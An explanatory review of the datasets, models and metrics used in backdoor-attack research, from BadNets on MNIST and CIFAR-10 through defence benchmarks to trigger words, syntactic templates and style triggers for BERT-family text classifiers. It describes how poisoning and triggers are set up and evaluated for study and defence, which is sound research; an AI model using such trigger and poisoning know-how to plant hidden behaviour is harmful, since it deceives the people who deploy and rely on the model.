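# Datasets and model architectures in backdoor research, and what they leave untested

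## What does a backdoor experiment consist of, and why do the dataset and the model matter?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose in advance, such as a patch of pixels, a rare word or a sound. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Some researchers call this a "trojan".

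Backdoors are a risk because training is expensive and many users download a dataset from strangers, rent a training service or take a finished model from a public repository. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), compares what an attacker can do in each case. Someone who supplies data can change only the data. A dishonest training service can also change how the model learns, and someone who supplies the finished model can change everything except what the user does with it afterwards.

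A few defences come with mathematical guarantees, but Li and colleagues judge that the assumptions behind these guarantees usually don't hold in practice. Most of what researchers know about backdoors therefore comes from experiments in which they plant a backdoor in their own model, then try to find or remove it.

### BadNets

Almost every later paper starts from the attack in *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tried on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had only four layers with weights and classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every clean image, so nothing else could set the backdoor off. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them a false label and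 retrained the network on the enlarged set.

They ran this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the trigger, every network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

Gu and colleagues called MNIST a toy benchmark, and a misread digit does little harm. The dataset was convenient because they could try many variants of the attack and inspect a small network to see what had happened. They used a standard network for the task and didn't change its design. In their scenario, the customer specifies the design and receives only the trained weights, so an attacker cannot add components.

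Gu and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment, using 8,612 images of US traffic signs and Faster R-CNN, a network that first locates objects in a picture and then classifies them. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. All three backdoored networks labelled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

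Changing the dataset already made a difference in 2017. In the MNIST networks, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, though groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues suspected that the filters were absent partly because the signs and their triggers appear at many sizes and angles. When they retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on Swedish signs, the backdoor survived in a weaker form, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones.

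### Convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers

The BadNets models were convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small window of the layer below and weights it using a small grid of numbers called a filter. All neurons in one channel share a filter, so the channel detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to shapes made up of these. The final layers compute a score for each class. AlexNet and VGG simply stack these layers one after another.

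Plain stacks of layers get harder to train as they get deeper. Residual networks, introduced in 2015, address this by adding shortcuts around layers. Each block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and passes on the sum $x + F(x)$, so the input can pass through unchanged when no correction is useful. Residual networks for images are still convolutional. ResNet-18 has 18 layers with learned weights. PreAct-ResNet18, which backdoor papers often use, applies normalisation and the non-linear function before each convolution instead of after it.

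A transformer splits its input into tokens instead of sliding a window over it. Tokens are words or word fragments in a text and square patches in an image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares each token with the others, turns the comparisons into weights and gives the token a weighted mixture of information from all of them. Distant parts of an input can therefore influence each other within a single layer. In models that generate text, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The language models BERT and GPT are transformers, and so is ViT-B/16, an image model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

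How much these designs differ in accuracy depends on the dataset. For *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained four networks without any attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy ranged from 92.09% for a VGG network to 96.56% for ViT-B/16. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the VGG network reached 44.94% and ViT-B/16 reached 76.98%.

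### One experiment on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a researcher picks this dataset, the PreAct-ResNet18 architecture, a BadNets patch as the trigger, and "aeroplane" (class 0) as the target label, which is the class the model should assign to triggered images. The remaining choice is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker alters.

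In the notation of Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate defences, the training set is $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, with $N$ images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$. A function $\varphi$ puts the trigger $t$ on an image and yields $\hat{x} = \varphi(x, t)$. If the attacker does this to $M$ images and gives each the target label $\hat{y}$, the poisoned part of the data is $\{(\hat{x}_i, \hat{y})\}$ and the poisoning rate is

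$$\epsilon = \frac{M}{N}.$$

At a rate of 1%, then, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 images. At 10%, a common default, the number is 5,000. (Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies and kept the originals. Adding 5,000 copies to 50,000 images makes the poisoned share of the final set about 9.1%.)

The researcher now trains the network in the usual way, with no step specific to the trigger. The network learns to associate the patch with the label because this reduces its training error, just as it learns to associate wings with "aeroplane".

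Two measurements follow. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the victim model $F$, the one with the backdoor, classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : F(x_i) = y_i\}}{\text{number of test images}}.$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images to which the model assigns the target label. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a correctly recognised aeroplane would otherwise count as a success for the attacker:

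$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq \hat{y},\ F(\varphi(x_i, t)) = \hat{y}\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq \hat{y}\}}.$$

Not every paper computes ASR in this way. On CIFAR-10 the formula leaves 9,000 test images, because each class has 1,000.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports the following results for this combination of choices at the 10% rate, before any defence and after four common ones.

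| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.32 | 95.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.96 | 1.48 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.31 | 57.13 |
| Neural attention distillation | 89.87 | 2.14 |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.05 | 1.27 |

Before any defence, the model classifies about 8,550 of the 9,000 triggered images as aeroplanes. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images, reduces that to about 130 and lowers clean accuracy by 1.36 points. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem tied to the backdoor and then fine-tunes the rest. It barely lowers clean accuracy here, but the model still gives more than half of the triggered images the attacker's label.

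Wu and colleagues fold the two changes into one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop that the defence causes. Fine-tuning scores 96.1% in this example. They also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label back, because a model can stop saying "aeroplane" and still be wrong.

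A defence may change a model's accuracy whether or not the model ever had a backdoor, and the accuracy column in a table like the one above cannot separate the two effects. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, therefore ran the same defences on a "never-poisoned twin", a model trained by the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images. Their clearest case is WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, fine-tuning raises the clean accuracy of a model backdoored with WaNet from 91.25% to 93.48%, but Xu and colleagues found that the twin gained about 2 points as well. BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet never lower the learning rate during training, so the model starts out under-trained and fine-tuning completes its training. When Xu and colleagues changed only that setting, fine-tuning and two related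 defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.78 points on average, instead of raising it by 1.84.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of defence

The experiment above uses a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images, so anyone who looks through the data may notice a ship labelled "aeroplane". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, and the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This is harder to spot but also harder to make work, since the network can recognise an aeroplane without the patch. Li and colleagues trace the approach to Turner and colleagues, who first distorted the images to make their natural features less useful, so that the network would rely more on the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 500 poisoned aeroplanes are 1% of the dataset but 10% of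 their class, and a clean-label attack with one target class can poison at most 10% of the dataset.

Triggers also vary. BadNets stamps a visible patch on one spot, while the Blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Some attacks compute a different trigger for each image. In others, including WaNet, the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

Researchers sort defences by the moment at which they act:

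- Before training, the defender filters the data. One method, VDC, uses a large language model to check whether the content of an image fits its label.
- During training, the defender changes the procedure so that the backdoor does not take hold. Anti-backdoor learning relies on the observation that networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the examples with suspicious early losses and then trains the network to unlearn them.
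- After training, the defender has only the finished model and usually some clean images. All four defences in the table belong here. Neural Cleanse, for instance, reconstructs a candidate trigger for each class and looks for a class that an unusually small patch can produce.

Wu and colleagues add defences that work while the model is in use, such as STRIP, which tries to reject inputs that contain the trigger. Nearly 60% of the 183 defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, and about a third act during it.

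Researchers testing a defence that acts after training must also choose how many clean images to give it. BackdoorBench gives fine-tuning and similar methods 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) used 500 in its main comparison. This choice affects how much accuracy the model loses. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning a never-poisoned model lowered its accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it.

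### Why the choices matter

A backdoor experiment establishes its result only for the dataset, model, trigger and poisoning rate it used. Changing one of these can change the result a lot.

A defence tested at only one poisoning rate can appear to work even though it fails at a lower one. Without a defence, a higher rate generally means a higher ASR. But on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and related defences often left more of the backdoor in place at intermediate rates than at 10%. They attribute this to the victim model's accuracy on the defender's clean images. At 5% the model already classified 99% of them correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and changed the network little. At 10% it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more. Against one clean-label attack, none of the 500 images that anti-backdoor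 learning set aside as suspicious was poisoned at a 5% rate, whereas all 500 were at 10%.

Xu and colleagues saw something similar with BadNets on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning reduced ASR to 5% or less in 11 of 11 runs with PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning rate, but in only 1 of 8 runs in their own set-up, which used ResNet-18 at 5%. The architecture, poisoning rate and training code all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the gap. When they repeated their learning-rate test with BadNets and WaNet at 1%, the rate in the 500-image example, most victim models never acquired the backdoor, so a defence had nothing to remove from them.

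Experiments with the same attack, dataset, architecture and rate can still give different results. In the table above, fine-pruning leaves an ASR of 57.13%, but Xu and colleagues used the same combination and got it to 5% or below in all 11 of their runs. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers in image classification, also found BadNets easy to remove by fine-pruning, in tests with a green patch in the centre of the image and a 2% rate. Some of the disagreement probably comes from fine-pruning's own settings, such as how many neurons to cut and how long to retrain.

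## Which image datasets and networks do vision papers use?

CIFAR-10 with a residual network, the combination in the worked example above, is close to a default in this field. For *SoK*, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset and residual networks the most common family of architectures. A few other datasets and architectures account for most of the rest. Nearly all of them come from ordinary image recognition, and backdoor researchers adopted them along with their code and quirks.

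### The general-purpose datasets

Most of the figures in the table below come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from *Backdoor Attack and Defense on Deep Learning* (Bai, Xing and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Size in pixels | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
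| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects, scenes | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | usually resized to 32 × 32 | 39,209 / 12,630 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Animals and objects | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 / 10,000 |
| ImageNet-1K | Animals and objects | 1,000 | usually resized to 224 × 224 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 |
| YouTube Faces | Faces in video clips | 1,595 people | varies | 3,425 videos in total |
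| PubFig | Faces of public figures | 200 people | varies | 58,797 in total |
| VGGFace | Faces of celebrities | 2,622 people | varies | 2.6 million in total |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities, with 40 attributes | 10,177 people | varies | 202,599 in total |
| LFW | Faces from news photographs | 5,749 people | 250 × 250 | 13,233 in total |

Researchers assembled MNIST to compare methods of reading handwriting, and backdoor papers have used it since BadNets. A small network is enough for it. Of the 13 MNIST results that Bai and colleagues collected from papers on attacks and defences, only one comes from a ResNet-18, and several come from networks with just two convolutional layers. Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, is harder but has the same image size, format and split, so researchers could swap it in without changing any code, though hardly any do. Li and colleagues cite 35 backdoor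 papers that use MNIST and four that use Fashion-MNIST.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from work on recognising objects in very small colour photographs. By 2017 they were standard tests for new image classifiers, so backdoor researchers could start from published training code and knew roughly what accuracy an unattacked model should reach. Each set has 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them into 100 classes of 500.

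The number of classes in a dataset limits both attackers and defenders. The maximum poisoning rate for a clean-label attack falls from 10% on CIFAR-10 to 1% on CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. When Abad and colleagues tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, on ImageNet-1K, poisoning an entire class still gave a lower poisoning rate than they used for other attacks. Neural Cleanse, a defence, solves one optimisation problem per class, which means ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet-1K.

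Tiny ImageNet was first made for a Stanford University course, whose students needed a dataset harder than CIFAR that didn't require a computing cluster. Backdoor researchers have much the same need. One pass through Tiny ImageNet's training set involves about eight times as many pixel values as a pass through CIFAR-10, compared with about 1,250 times as many for ImageNet-1K at 224 × 224.

### Traffic signs and faces

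Li and colleagues single out recognizing traffic signs and faces as tasks that need strict security guarantees. An attacker might want a car to drive past a stop sign or a face scanner to admit a stranger.

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, comes from a 2011 competition. Gu and colleagues had used US signs for BadNets, but GTSRB has about six times as many images, and each shows a single sign already cropped from the street scene, so researchers don't need a network like Faster R-CNN to find it. Once resized to 32 × 32, the images suit the same networks as CIFAR-10, with 43 outputs instead of ten. This convenience probably explains much of why Li and colleagues cite 39 papers that use GTSRB and only three that use the US set. Cropping also makes the task easier than the real one, because a cropped sign fills most of the frame, whereas the smallest signs in the US images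 measure 6 × 6 pixels, which leaves very little room for a trigger.

Li and colleagues count 34,799 training images in GTSRB, while Bai and colleagues count 39,209, though both count 12,630 test images. The 4,410-image difference is probably a validation set that is split off in one widely used copy of the data. BTSR, a Belgian traffic sign dataset, has larger images (224 × 224) but fewer of them for training. Only one result in Bai and colleagues' collection uses it.

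Face datasets are also useful because a person can wear the trigger. In 2017 Chen and colleagues, who also introduced the Blended attack, proposed eyeglass frames as a trigger for face recognition. Later studies tried sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this work that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A patch that software pastes onto the same pixels of every image doesn't have these problems.

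The face datasets are awkward as benchmarks, however. Their makers had other tasks in mind:

- LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) is for deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and most people in it appear only once. A classifier with one class per person would have nothing left to test on, so a backdoor paper has to cut the set down or change the task.
- CelebA is for predicting attributes, such as whether someone is smiling or wearing glasses. Before running a standard backdoor experiment, researchers must decide which attributes will serve as classes. Three yes-or-no attributes taken together, for example, give eight classes.
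- The makers of VGGFace kept its celebrities separate from those in popular face benchmarks, which lets a researcher train on one set and test on people the network has never seen.
- YouTube Faces is for recognising people in video, so researchers who want single images have to choose frames.

Most face datasets have no official split into training and test images, as Li and colleagues point out, so each paper makes its own. Two papers that use PubFig may not include the same people. The version that Li and colleagues describe has 58,797 images of 200 people, while the one in Bai and colleagues' survey has 13,838 images of 83 people.

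### What "ImageNet" means

The same problem is worse for ImageNet, because many papers cite it as evidence that a method works on realistic images. The full collection, which Bai and colleagues describe, has over 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. In image classification papers, "ImageNet" nearly always means ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class subset used in an annual recognition contest, but in backdoor papers it sometimes means a much smaller dataset.

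Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 are two smaller datasets derived from ImageNet. The results that Bai and colleagues collected from Kolouri and colleagues include some on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Liu and colleagues used STL-10, which has ten classes at 96 × 96 pixels and only 500 labelled training images per class.

Other results are labelled only "ImageNet", which makes them harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues list a backdoored ResNet-18 by Huang and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 80.23%, and one by Wang and colleagues with 89.83%. When Abad and colleagues trained the same architecture on all 1,000 classes, they got between 63.77% and 65.15% on poisoned data and, oddly, only 57.72% on clean data. Neither 80.23% nor 89.83% is plausible as ordinary accuracy on all of ImageNet-1K. Huang and Wang probably used subsets, unless they counted an answer as correct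 whenever the true class was among the model's five best guesses. Their subsets may well have differed, since one ResNet-18 scored almost ten points more than the other, though differences in training could explain part of that gap.

Choosing a subset changes the experiment, because with fewer classes Neural Cleanse takes less computation and a clean-label attacker can poison a larger share of the data. To repeat an experiment on "a subset of ImageNet", a reader needs to know at least which classes the subset contains, how many images each class has and how large the images are.

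### The networks

Researchers developed most of the common networks while competing for accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The exception is MobileNet, which Google designed to run on phones.

| Network | First published | Design |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 2014 | A plain stack of convolutional layers with small filters |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | Convolutional blocks with shortcuts around them |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 2016 | ResNet-18 with the normalisation and non-linear function moved ahead of each convolution |
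| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | Blocks in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers |
| MobileNet | 2017 | Each convolution split into two cheaper steps |
| ViT-B/16 | 2020 | A transformer that reads the image as patches of 16 × 16 pixels |

ResNet-18 is popular because it is the smallest of the standard residual networks, trains quickly, and still classifies well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bai and colleagues' collection of papers is not a representative sample, but 14 of its 21 results on CIFAR-10 come from residual networks of some kind. Two come from VGG networks and one from a ViT.

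The name ResNet-18 can also refer to two slightly different networks. The original was designed for images of 224 × 224 pixels, and its first layers reduce the width and height to a quarter. They would shrink a CIFAR-10 image to 8 × 8 before the first residual block, so code for CIFAR-10 usually replaces them with layers that shrink the image less. A paper that reports ResNet-18 results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K has therefore often tested two variants.

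Papers use PreAct-ResNet18 largely because earlier papers did. Nguyen and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB for two influential attacks, including WaNet, and the BackdoorBench results on CIFAR-10 quoted earlier also come from it. Using the same architecture makes new results easier to compare with these. Its layers are so similar to ResNet-18's that testing on both adds little variety.

VGG differs more from a residual network because it has no shortcuts, so a defence that works on both at least doesn't depend on them. VGG is also common in work on faces. The VGGFace dataset came with a VGG network, and Bai and colleagues list backdoor results on VGGFace from two papers, both of which used a 16-layer VGG design. DenseNet has many more connections between layers than a residual network. It is much less common than VGG, and Bai and colleagues' collection has no DenseNet results. MobileNet,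 which runs on phones and other small devices, appears in the collection only once, in a defence paper that tested it on GTSRB.

ViT-B/16 differs most from the other networks and is the hardest to fit into the usual experiment. It splits images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives only four patches for a CIFAR-10 image, so researchers normally enlarge the image first. They also tend to start from a network pretrained on a much larger dataset, because a transformer learns poorly from only 50,000 images. Pretraining is probably why Abad and colleagues measured an accuracy of 91.09% for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 without any attack, against 76.87% for ResNet-18 and 72.44% for VGG-19. When only the ViT is pretrained, comparing it with a ResNet also compares two training histories, and it is hard to know whether the architecture or the pretraining made a backdoor easier or harder to remove.

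Abad and colleagues tried four architectures on MNIST, and all had an accuracy between 98.06% and 99.14%. Testing several networks reveals little about how architecture affects clean accuracy if the dataset is so easy that they all score about the same.

### What 183 defence papers used

Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences. The five AI conferences published 133 of them, and the four security conferences published the rest. They then added STRIP and fine-pruning, which had appeared elsewhere but were the second and third most popular baselines (older defences that a new one has to beat). About three quarters of the 181 papers date from 2023 or later, even though the data for 2025 are incomplete.

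They went through each paper by hand and recorded the same items in a spreadsheet, including the datasets, architectures, attacks, baselines, what the defender had to know, and whether the code was available (it was for about 80% of papers). The sample leaves out journals and all other conferences, so it describes papers that passed demanding reviewers. Practice elsewhere could be better or worse.

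Most of the papers test their defence on three datasets, and few use more than six. They typically include one to three model families, where ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet and PreAct-ResNet all count as one family. Residual networks are the most common, followed by VGG and vision transformers, and then by small custom convolutional networks and DenseNet.

Vision transformers are less well covered than their third place suggests. Abad and colleagues call them largely unexplored, and their transformer group is broad, since it includes the image half of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and captions together.

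Over 73% of defences are evaluated on at least one of two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, often alongside others. This figure comes from the review's introduction. The conclusion says instead that 73% evaluate *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which can't be right. Those papers would use at most two datasets, so no more than 27% of papers could use three. Either one or two would then be the most common number of datasets, because at least one of those groups would contain 36.5% of the papers or more. Yet Abad and colleagues found that three was the most common.

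ImageNet-1K appears in about 20% of the 183 papers. Some of those papers deal with text or other kinds of data, so the share among vision papers alone must be somewhat higher. The 20% may also include papers that used only a subset of ImageNet, in which case even fewer have tested a defence on all 1,000 classes.

These papers mostly test old attacks. A typical paper tests between one and five, and the two most common are BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. According to Abad and colleagues, the most recent of the five most tested attacks is SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi published SIG in 2019, but Abad and colleagues date it to 2021. They cite a 2021 paper by Fields and colleagues on "trojan signatures", traces that a backdoor leaves in a network's weights, presumably because the names are similar.

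Correcting the date can only make the five attacks older, so the point about outdated tests still holds. Some other dates in the review need checking before anyone reuses them. For example, its summary of attacks lists AdvDoor at a 2022 AI conference, but its reference list gives a 2021 symposium on software testing.

The baselines are also dated. Papers usually compare a new defence with five or six older ones, and the most recent of the five most popular is anti-backdoor learning, from 2021. A 2025 paper can therefore report beating every baseline without comparing against any defence from the previous three years.

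Li and colleagues had tried to steer researchers towards a broader set. Their survey first appeared in 2020, and a later revision recommends twelve image datasets so that results would be comparable and fair:

- For general image recognition: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet.
- For traffic signs: GTSRB and the US set.
- For faces: YouTube Faces, PubFig, VGGFace, its successor VGGFace2 and LFW.

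Papers typically use three datasets, so few can have followed this advice in full. The citations in the survey by Li and colleagues are concentrated on a few datasets, with 60 papers cited for CIFAR, 39 for GTSRB, 35 for MNIST and 33 for ImageNet. None of the other eight datasets has more than 13. Faces were less neglected than these counts suggest, since 28 papers used at least one face dataset, but those papers were spread across five datasets, so few of their results can be compared directly.

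The recommended list has neither Tiny ImageNet nor CelebA, both of which Bai and colleagues included in their 2024 survey. So researchers did widen their choice of datasets a little, though not always to the recommended ones. CIFAR's strong position hardly changed.

### The case for small datasets

There are decent arguments for using small datasets, the most obvious being that they take less compute. Backdoor experiments multiply quickly. Comparing five defences against five attacks at three poisoning rates, with everything repeated three times, means training 45 victim models and running defences 225 times for a single dataset and architecture. A small university group can manage that on CIFAR-10.

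Large backdoor studies on ImageNet-1K are probably impractical for many researchers because they require so much computing. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for about 2,800 completed runs on three datasets, of which ImageNet-1K was the largest. Runs on ImageNet-1K often hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. The whole study, including preparation and failed attempts, used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

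A single run can mislead. Abad and colleagues repeated one combination ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. For a group that must choose, ten runs on CIFAR-10 are better evidence of whether a defence works reliably than one run on ImageNet-1K, even though CIFAR-10 is an easier problem.

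A new defence also needs to be compared with earlier ones, and most earlier results are for CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues accept that its dominance makes studies easier to compare, but they worry about how far the results apply elsewhere. Small networks are also easier to inspect, as Gu and colleagues did with the filters of their MNIST network.

These are good reasons to start with CIFAR-10, but weaker reasons to add a second and third dataset so similar to it. Bai and colleagues' collection includes one of the two attacks by Nguyen and colleagues, with results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Three datasets is the typical number. These three differ in subject, but none has images larger than 32 × 32 pixels or more than 43 classes.

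Abad and colleagues recommend prioritizing the variety of datasets and architectures over their number. They suggest pairing a simple dataset with a complex one, and an older architecture such as VGG with a ViT. A group without the resources to use ImageNet-1K could replace MNIST with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images with four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's.

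## Which datasets and language models do papers on text classification use?

SST-2 with BERT is the nearest equivalent in text classification to CIFAR-10 with a residual network. SST-2 is a set of sentences from film reviews, and BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018. Six attack and defence papers from 2021 to 2025 use this pair. Six papers are too few to be a representative sample, but their experiments differ a lot even when the datasets have the same names.

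### The datasets

| Dataset | Texts and task | Classes | Average words | Training / test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 19.3 | 6,920 / 1,821 |
| OLID | Tweets, offensive or not | 2 | 25.2 | 13,240 / 860 |
| HSOL | Tweets, toxic or not | 2 | one tweet | 5,823 / 2,485 |
| HateSpeech | Forum posts, hateful or not | 2 | 18.3 | 7,703 / 2,000 |
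| AG News | News items, by topic | 4 | 37.8 | 120,000 / 7,600 |
| TweetEval-Emotion | Tweets, by emotion | 4 | 19.6 | 3,257 / 1,421 |
| TREC | Questions, by type of answer | 6 | 10.2 | 4,952 / 500 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | about 230 | 25,000 / 25,000 |

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the average lengths for SST-2, OLID and AG News. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) gives those for HateSpeech, TweetEval-Emotion and TREC.

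Papers often combine SST-2 (sentiment), OLID (moderation) and AG News (topic classification). The four topics in AG News are World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Some papers use HSOL instead of OLID, including *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

The names of the moderation datasets are easy to confuse. Gupta and colleagues use "HateSpeech" for posts from a white supremacist forum. *BEDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a collection of 24,783 tweets, and HSOL seems to be a reduced version of that collection.

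IMDB's texts are much longer than those in the other datasets. Wu, Peng and colleagues use it only as clean data for an older defence that they compare with their own, and don't attack a model trained on it. They count 100,000 reviews, although only 50,000 have labels.

### The language models

The first attacks targeted LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal memory as they go. In 2019, Dai and colleagues planted a backdoor in an LSTM that classified IMDB reviews. Later papers mostly use BERT and its variants.

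BERT is a transformer in which every token receives information from the tokens on both sides of it. Google trained it on a large amount of text by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. To turn it into a classifier, a researcher adds a small layer that converts BERT's summary of the text into a score for each class, then fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples, usually for three to ten passes through the data. In most of these experiments the attacker poisons only the fine-tuning data.

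The other common models are variants of BERT:

- RoBERTa has nearly the same design, but its makers trained it for longer and on more text.
- DistilBERT has half as many layers and learned to imitate BERT. It has 67 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the basic version of BERT.
- ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has only 11 million parameters.

Testing on several of these models adds less variety than you might expect from their names. In *KALLIMA*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on clean data, and the three models' accuracies differed by at most 2.4 points on each of SST-2, OLID and AG News. In *NCL*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023) report results only for BERT and state that RoBERTa and DistilBERT give the same results.

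That may hold for their defence, but how well an attack works can depend on the model. When Wu, Peng and colleagues used a writing style as the trigger on SST-2, with no defence applied, the attack success rate was 85.14% with BERT-base, 98.42% with the larger BERT and 99.32% with RoBERTa.

### Why the texts are short

Papers use short texts partly because they take less compute. The computation in a transformer's attention layers grows with the square of the text's length. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, and some IMDB reviews are longer than that. SST-2 sentences fit easily, and fine-tuning BERT on 6,920 of them takes minutes on one graphics card.

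Short texts also suit the attackers' tools, because the models that rewrite a text in another style or grammatical form mostly work on single sentences. People can also read short texts quickly. Chen, Dong and colleagues asked five annotators to label 60 sentences for each trigger, to see whether the poisoned sentences still matched their labels. They did this only for SST-2, because even a check this small was too expensive to repeat on OLID and AG News.

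The rest of the explanation for these choices is probably precedent. Gan and colleagues took their target labels from two earlier papers, and Li, Zeng and colleagues chose their datasets "in line with prior research". Moderation at least gives an attacker a plausible motive, which is to get abusive posts past a filter, so the usual target label for OLID is "not offensive". It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from having a negative film review classified as positive.

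### How triggers depend on the length of the text

The simplest trigger is a string such as "cf" or "bb" that rarely occurs in clean text. One such word makes up about 5% of an average SST-2 sentence but only about 0.4% of an average IMDB review. If the model receives only the beginning of a long review, a trigger near the end has no effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues inserted one trigger word into each SST-2 sentence and each OLID tweet but three into each AG News item, so the same attack varies in strength across datasets.

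Gupta and colleagues spread the trigger over many ordinary words, such as "just", "really" and "even". They use a masked language model to find places where each word would sound natural. The attack can make at most 0.35 changes per word, which is six in a 19-word sentence and three in a ten-word question. A longer text would allow many more changes, but they tested only short texts.

A fixed sentence used as the trigger is a stronger signal. Chen, Dong and colleagues used "I watch this movie" for SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" for the other two datasets. Four words lengthen an average SST-2 sentence by a fifth, and a reader may well notice them, though they would be much easier to miss in a 230-word review.

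In a syntactic backdoor attack, the trigger is a grammatical template, usually an opening clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb. A paraphrasing model rewrites each poisoned text to fit the template. Gan and colleagues found that the model turned "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" into "when you were an hour, it was a success". Gupta and colleagues doubt that long, complicated sentences can be made to fit a single template. To poison a whole paragraph, the attacker would also have to decide how many of its sentences to rewrite.

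A style trigger is a way of writing, so a longer text gives the model more evidence of it. Rewriting a longer text in that style may also change its meaning more. Gupta and colleagues imitate the Bible, as do Zhai and colleagues, while Wu, Peng and colleagues imitate poetry.

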